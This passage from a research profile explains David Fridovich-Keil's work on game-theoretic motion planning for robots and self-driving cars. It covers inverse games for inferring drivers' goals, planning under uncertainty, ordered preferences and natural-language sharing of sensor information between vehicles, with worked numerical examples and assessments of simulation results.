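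A much simpler rule, which considers only people within 1.5 metres, did almost as well, at 0.48 metres. The difference is smaller than the standard error of about 0.04 metres, so this test is weak evidence that a trained network is better than a distance rule. The two were also about equally accurate at predicting how real pedestrians moved in a set of recordings. The network accepts only ten players, so with 20 it needed a distance rule anyway. The results better support the claim that a robot can ignore most of a crowd and perform nearly as well.

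Qiu and colleagues made the problem harder by no longer giving the robot the other players' goals. A second network had to estimate them, and with ten players the average prediction error nearly doubled, from 0.25 to 0.48 metres.

### The problems he left open in 2020

Fridovich-Keil's dissertation ends with a list of eight open problems, and the first is unknown objectives. ILQ Games requires every player's objective in advance, but a car can't directly observe what other drivers want. He thought traffic might be one of the easier cases because most drivers want to stay in their lane, make progress and avoid a crash. A car might only have to learn how much weight each driver gives to these aims. He has since worked extensively on inferring players' objectives, a problem known as an *inverse game*.

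ILQ Games also assumes that players see the whole state, but at a real junction a parked lorry may keep a driver from seeing whether another car is there. Fridovich-Keil considered such hidden information especially hard to handle theoretically. The games have no randomness, although human drivers are unpredictable, and they treat everyone as acting alone, although people sometimes cooperate.

He also questioned whether a Nash equilibrium describes people's behaviour well. Computation can't settle this, so he called for measurements of how close people come to equilibrium and whether another concept, such as a leader and a follower, fits them better. The list also includes designing cost functions that keep a robot safe when it plans only a few seconds ahead, and handling model errors that are not adversarial. FaSTrack's worst-case approach makes sense for gusts of wind but less so for the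 springs in a robot's joints. He and his colleagues had begun using reinforcement learning to correct such errors, but with guarantees only for a restricted type of correction.

The remaining problem is choosing among equilibria. The junction table had two, and the hallway had at least three. If a robot and a person aim for different ones, they may both go at the junction, or both step to the same side in the hallway.

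Peters, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues made a first attempt at this in *Inference-Based Strategy Alignment for General-Sum Differential Games* (2020). They assume that the people nearby have already settled on an equilibrium, perhaps through subtle cues that a robot can't read. The robot then infers which equilibrium they chose and acts in line with it.

The robot runs ILQ Games from many random starting strategies to find several possible equilibria. Each one predicts where everybody will be a moment later. The robot compares these predictions with what it sees and updates the probability of each equilibrium, much as the earlier work updated model confidence. It then follows its strategy from the most likely equilibrium. For example, if a car at the junction starts to brake, the robot raises the probability that the driver expects the robot to go first.

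In simulations with one robot and two people, Peters and colleagues found this improved the robot's predictions and lowered the costs for all three. But the method assumes the two people agree. In his dissertation, Fridovich-Keil wrote that later work should drop that assumption and allow for people who don't follow any equilibrium.

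## What has his research since Berkeley added, and what does he say safe autonomy needs?

Fridovich-Keil's CAREER award now funds a larger project that includes the first open problem in his dissertation, working out what other people want.

### The CAREER project

Fridovich-Keil's poster *CAREER* sets out three questions. The first is how to infer the structure of an interaction when the participants may not be fully rational and some may lead while others follow. The second is how and when to design incentives that produce a good outcome. The third is how to build algorithms that cope with errors in the model, including errors that aren't normally distributed.

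The project concerns systems in which computers, people and the physical world interact, such as road traffic, air traffic and map apps. According to UT Austin (2024), engineers often design these systems without considering how people will respond. A map app might send drivers through a quiet neighbourhood and cause congestion there, or someone might feed the app false data and send traffic the wrong way.

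Fridovich-Keil gave the example of road tolls, which an operator could set in the morning and change in the early afternoon to clear the routes people are about to take. He compared this to planning several moves ahead in chess.

A simplified example with invented numbers shows how a toll changes an equilibrium. Drivers can take a bypass, which always takes 30 minutes, or a direct road, which takes 30x minutes if a share x of them use it. Without a toll, they all take the direct road, which then takes 30 minutes, because nobody can save time by switching. If the direct road has a toll that drivers dislike as much as a 15-minute delay, the routes are equally attractive when 30x + 15 = 30. Half the drivers then take each route, and the average journey falls to 22.5 minutes.

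A toll worth τ minutes gives x = 1 − τ/30, so each extra minute moves a thirtieth of the drivers to the bypass. According to the poster, the project is possible because a computer can likewise calculate how a Nash equilibrium shifts when the numbers that define the game change. A planner can use this calculation to improve a toll, and an observer can use it in reverse to infer the costs behind people's behaviour. All the progress listed on the poster is of the second kind, such as learning which driver feels responsible for avoiding a collision during a lane change.

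### Working out what drivers want

The merging example shows why an observer can't study each driver separately. Suppose the second driver still prefers 10 metres per second, but the first driver's preferred speed is an unknown θ. The first driver's cost is then (a − θ)² + (a + b − 16)², and the equilibrium speeds are:

a = (2θ + 6)/3 and b = 12 − θ/3

If the first car travels at 10 and the second at 8, the first driver's preferred speed, θ, must be 12. The first driver has slowed down to merge, but an observer who ignored the game would conclude that this driver prefers 10.

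Measurements also contain errors. If the observer measures 10.4 for the first car and 8 for the second, no value of θ fits both. The first measurement alone gives θ = 12.6. The value whose equilibrium comes closest to both measurements, by least squares, is 12.48, which is slightly nearer the true value because the second driver's reaction also carries information about the first driver.

Peters, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues (2021), in *Inferring Objectives in Continuous Dynamic Games from Noise-Corrupted Partial State Observations*, applied the same idea to whole journeys. Each driver's cost is a weighted sum of five terms, for distance from the goal, closeness to others, speed, turning and acceleration. Given noisy measurements y, the computer looks for the weights θ, the path x and the control inputs u that

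maximise p(y | x, u), subject to (x, u) being a Nash equilibrium of the game with weights θ.

The equilibrium is open-loop and only local. Doubling all of a driver's weights would not change the driver's behaviour, so the researchers fix the sum of the weights at 1. To get a starting guess, they ignore the game and compute the physically possible path that best fits the measurements.

Earlier methods treated the path as given and searched for the weights that came closest to making it an equilibrium. They needed exact measurements of every state and control input, which an outside observer doesn't have. For a fair comparison, Peters and colleagues added a first step to the older method to estimate the missing information.

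They simulated two cars avoiding each other for 25 seconds and made 880 noisy recordings, 40 at each of 22 noise levels. Without noise, both methods recovered the weights. The older method failed completely on 104 of the recordings, producing costs for which the computer could not find an equilibrium. When the recordings left out the cars' speeds, it failed 218 times. The new method never failed in this way and was also more accurate in a simulation of five cars on a highway.

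The simulated drivers were playing an equilibrium of a game with these five cost terms, so the test shows that the method tolerates noise, but not that it would work for people who have other aims or don't play an equilibrium.

The 2021 method analysed interactions that were already over. *Online and Offline Learning of Player Objectives from Partial Observations in Dynamic Games* (Peters, Rubies-Royo and colleagues, 2023) adapted it to interactions still under way. The newer method includes future time steps in the game, so it can attribute a manoeuvre to something that hasn't happened yet. In one run, a car turned left early to avoid meeting another car later. The older method had to treat the last observation as the end of the game, so it could attribute the turn only to an extreme dislike of being near other cars. It therefore wrongly predicted that the two would quickly drive apart.

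With five observed time steps, the new method predicted the next ten better than the older one did with fifteen. It took longer to compute, though the researchers had not tried to make it fast. In the highway simulation, it used the last five seconds of observations to predict the next ten. The researchers left its use on a real vehicle, which would act on the predictions, to later work.

### Planning for more than one possibility

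These methods return a single best estimate. When a car has just come into view, its motion may fit turning left and going straight equally well, which makes the choice between them almost arbitrary.

An example with invented penalties shows why this is dangerous. A robot car can go first or wait. Waiting carries a penalty of 5 whatever the oncoming car does. Going first carries no penalty if the oncoming car continues straight, but a penalty of 100 if it turns left across the robot's path. If the probability of a left turn is 30 per cent, a robot that acts on the single most likely goal goes first, with an expected penalty of 30, while one that weighs both possibilities waits, with a penalty of 5. Going first is better only if the probability of a left turn is below 5 per cent.

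To plan like this, a robot needs a probability distribution over the other driver's goals, and it needs it quickly. Liu, Peters and colleagues (2024), in *Auto-Encoding Bayesian Inverse Games*, get one from a variational autoencoder, a pair of neural networks that learns to compress data and reconstruct it. It works as follows:

1. The first network takes the last 15 time steps of both cars' positions and headings. It returns a distribution over lists of 16 numbers, which have no physical meaning of their own.
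2. The computer draws samples from that distribution, and the second network turns each sample into a possible goal for the other driver.
3. During training, a game solver works out how the cars would move if that were the goal. The computer adjusts both networks to make these movements match the recorded ones.

Nobody has to label the recordings with the drivers' true goals. The networks also learn a *prior*, meaning how likely each goal is before the robot observes anything. Training took 14 hours on 560 simulated encounters. After that, the robot can infer goals without solving any games, and drawing 1,000 possible goals takes about 7 milliseconds.

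Liu and colleagues ran 1,500 simulated trials at a junction where the other driver either turned left or went straight. They counted a trial as a collision if the cars came closer than they ever did in trials where the robot was given the true goal. The table shows the percentage of left-turn trials with a collision.

| What the robot plans for | Other car arrives first | Robot arrives first |
|---|---|---|
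| The whole distribution of goals | 0.00 | 0.86 |
| The most likely goal in that distribution | 0.78 | 2.24 |
| The goal that best fits the observed motion, with no prior | 17.05 | 7.59 |
| A goal drawn from the prior, ignoring the observed motion | 17.83 | 7.59 |

Most of the improvement is between the second and third rows. Both planners act on a single goal, but one combines the observed motion with a learned prior. Planning for the whole distribution adds less. The percentages in the first column match a group of 129 trials, in which one collision would be 0.78 per cent. The second column is better evidence. There, the planner that used only the most likely goal sometimes sped up at the same moment as the other car, and both had to brake. The planner that used the whole distribution avoided this but was overcautious in a few trials where the other car went straight.

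Another simulation tested whether the distribution widens when a driver's behavior doesn't show how fast they want to go. The networks returned a wide distribution close to the prior when the driver was stuck behind a slower car, and a narrow one around the driver's true desired speed when the road ahead was clear.

All these tests drew the drivers' goals from the same distribution as the training data. A robot that learned its prior in one city might do worse in another where left turns are less common.

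Jain, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Inverse Games with High-Dimensional Multi-Modal Observations*, added camera images, which can help before a car has moved far enough to show where it is going. In the CARLA driving simulator, they coloured every car that would turn left blue and every car that would go straight red, as a stand-in for turn signals. When the other car turned left and arrived first, the collision rate was 0.0 per cent with images and 1.57 per cent without. Each version had 500 runs in total, so the difference is at most seven collisions. The robot also did less unnecessary steering with images. Colour always matched the car's route in this test, and real visual clues are seldom so reliable.

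### Putting goals in order

In all these games, each player adds its goals together in a weighted sum, so a large enough gain in speed can outweigh a loss of safety. Suppose a car can safely travel at up to 8 metres per second, but its passenger would like to go at 12. With a weight w on safety, the cost of speed v is:

w · max(0, v − 8) + (v − 12)²

If w is 4, the best speed is 10, which is unsafe. If w is 8, the best speed is 8, which is the safe limit. But if the passenger is in a hurry and wants to go at 20, the same weight of 8 gives a speed of 16, twice the limit.

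Ranking the goals avoids this. The car first finds all the speeds that minimise the safety cost, which are those up to 8. It then picks the one closest to what the passenger wants. That speed is 8, no matter how much of a hurry the passenger is in.

Lee, Peters and Fridovich-Keil (2024), in *You Can't Always Get What You Want*, extended this to several players, each with its own ranking, and called the result a *game of ordered preference*. Each player solves a nested problem with its most important goal innermost. Less important goals affect only the choice among plans that are best for the more important ones. Each player's plans depend on what the other players do.

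In one of their examples, an ambulance is behind a passenger car. Reaching the destination ranks above obeying the speed limit for the ambulance, and the order is reversed for the car. Avoiding a collision is not in either ranking because it is a hard constraint. In the solution, the ambulance slows to keep its distance, and the car briefly exceeds the speed limit to get out of the way. An ambulance with this ranking could in principle drive at any speed, so Lee and colleagues suggest engineers could add an absolute maximum speed as a higher-ranked goal.

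To solve a nested problem, the computer replaces the innermost level with the conditions that its solution must satisfy. These conditions include a multiplier for each constraint, which is roughly how much worse the best achievable result gets if the constraint is tightened slightly. Either the multiplier is zero or the constraint is exactly at its limit. Numerical methods have difficulty with this either-or condition, so Lee and colleagues start with a looser version of it and make it stricter in stages, using each solution as the next starting guess.

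The multipliers then become unknowns at the next level out, where they add more conditions and multipliers. With one decision and one inequality constraint, the innermost level has two unknowns and the next has six. The number of unknowns grows exponentially with the number of ranks.

Lee and colleagues compared ranking goals by priority with combining them in weighted sums, using 100 difficult starting positions for an ambulance and two cars. The ranking algorithm failed to converge in six of them, where the vehicles were almost in a line, while the weighted versions always converged. In the other 94, ranking got the ambulance closer to its destination on average. The advantage was clear when the weighted sums gave each goal at most ten times the weight of the one below. At 30 or 50 times, it was small and varied a lot from case to case. The two cars' results were practically the same with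 both methods. Part of the case for ranking is therefore that it avoids having to find the right weights.

*Approximate solutions to games of ordered preference* (2025) explores a quicker method for vehicles that replan continually. It uses iterative best response, the repeated correction from the merging example, and starts from the previous plan moved forward in time. This avoids solving for all the vehicles at once in one huge problem, but it is guaranteed to converge only in certain kinds of game.

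The March 2026 paper *Breaking Exponential Complexity in Games of Ordered Preference* gives a smaller set of conditions, whose number grows polynomially rather than exponentially with the number of players and ranks. If the number of unknowns tripled with each extra rank, for example, six ranks would need 243 times as many as one. If it grew with the square of the number of ranks, they would need 36 times as many. Every equilibrium must satisfy the new conditions, but a plan that satisfies them may not be an equilibrium.

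### Cars that describe what they see

A robot may also not know simple facts, such as whether a car is approaching behind a parked lorry. In *UNCAP*, Bhatt, Siva and colleagues (2025), including Fridovich-Keil, Topcu and Chinchali, proposed that self-driving cars tell each other such facts in short sentences. A sentence takes far less bandwidth than raw camera or laser data, and cars with different sensors and software can all use it.

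In an October 2026 article for the website Robohub, Bhatt, Li and colleagues, in *Neurosymbolic planning using natural language communication for cooperative autonomous vehicles*, describe four stages:

1. Each car regularly broadcasts its position and direction, which takes only a few bytes.
2. The receiving car picks out the neighbours that are close and likely to affect its path. It ignores a car driving away from the junction, for example.
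3. Those neighbours describe what they see and how confident they are. The receiving car gives more weight to reports that reduce its uncertainty.
4. A vision-language model, an AI model that handles both images and text, uses the combined description to decide whether to merge, wait or yield.

The system uses existing models without further training. It applies *conformal prediction* to make the confidence figures meaningful. This statistical method checks a model's confidence against how often the model has been right on known examples. Its usual guarantee assumes that new situations resemble those examples.

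*Mutual information* measures how much a report reduces uncertainty. Suppose a car is equally likely to be coming or not, which is one bit of uncertainty. A report that is right 90 per cent of the time removes about 0.53 bits, and one that is right 60 per cent of the time removes only about 0.03. The first report is roughly 18 times as informative, even if both use the same words.

The researchers tested UNCAP in the CARLA simulator on OPV2V, a standard benchmark that includes highway merges and city junctions where vehicles often block each other's view. These simulations are a reasonable first test of whether shared descriptions help, but they can't show how the system would perform on real roads. Calibrated confidence helps with honest mistakes, but a car that deliberately sent false reports with high confidence would be a harder problem. UNCAP also relies on a general-purpose model for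 the final decision, so it lacks a worst-case guarantee like FaSTrack's.

### What he says about safe autonomy

In a 2021 UT Austin interview, Fridovich-Keil said he imagines himself driving and thinks about how he would react to an oncoming car and whether his own driving is reasonable.

He has since put more emphasis on priorities among objectives. According to the Oden Institute's 2026 profile, he thinks a driverless car should not treat all its objectives equally, and that avoiding collisions must come before goals such as speed. He also said the purpose of solving games is to find "what decision-makers should rationally wish to do".

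In the Robohub article, Fridovich-Keil and his co-authors argue that a car has to decide whom to consult and how much to believe them, since "not every message deserves the same level of trust".

In these interviews and articles, Fridovich-Keil discusses the safety of particular systems, but not wider risks from AI or how governments should regulate it.

He told the Oden Institute that he has shifted his attention beyond vehicles to energy, supply chains and financial systems. Decisions about generating and using power affect the reliability of the grid, and in supply chains and financial systems, decisions at one level shape outcomes across the whole network. He also co-wrote *Simulation Distillation* (2026), a sign of another shift, towards robot learning.
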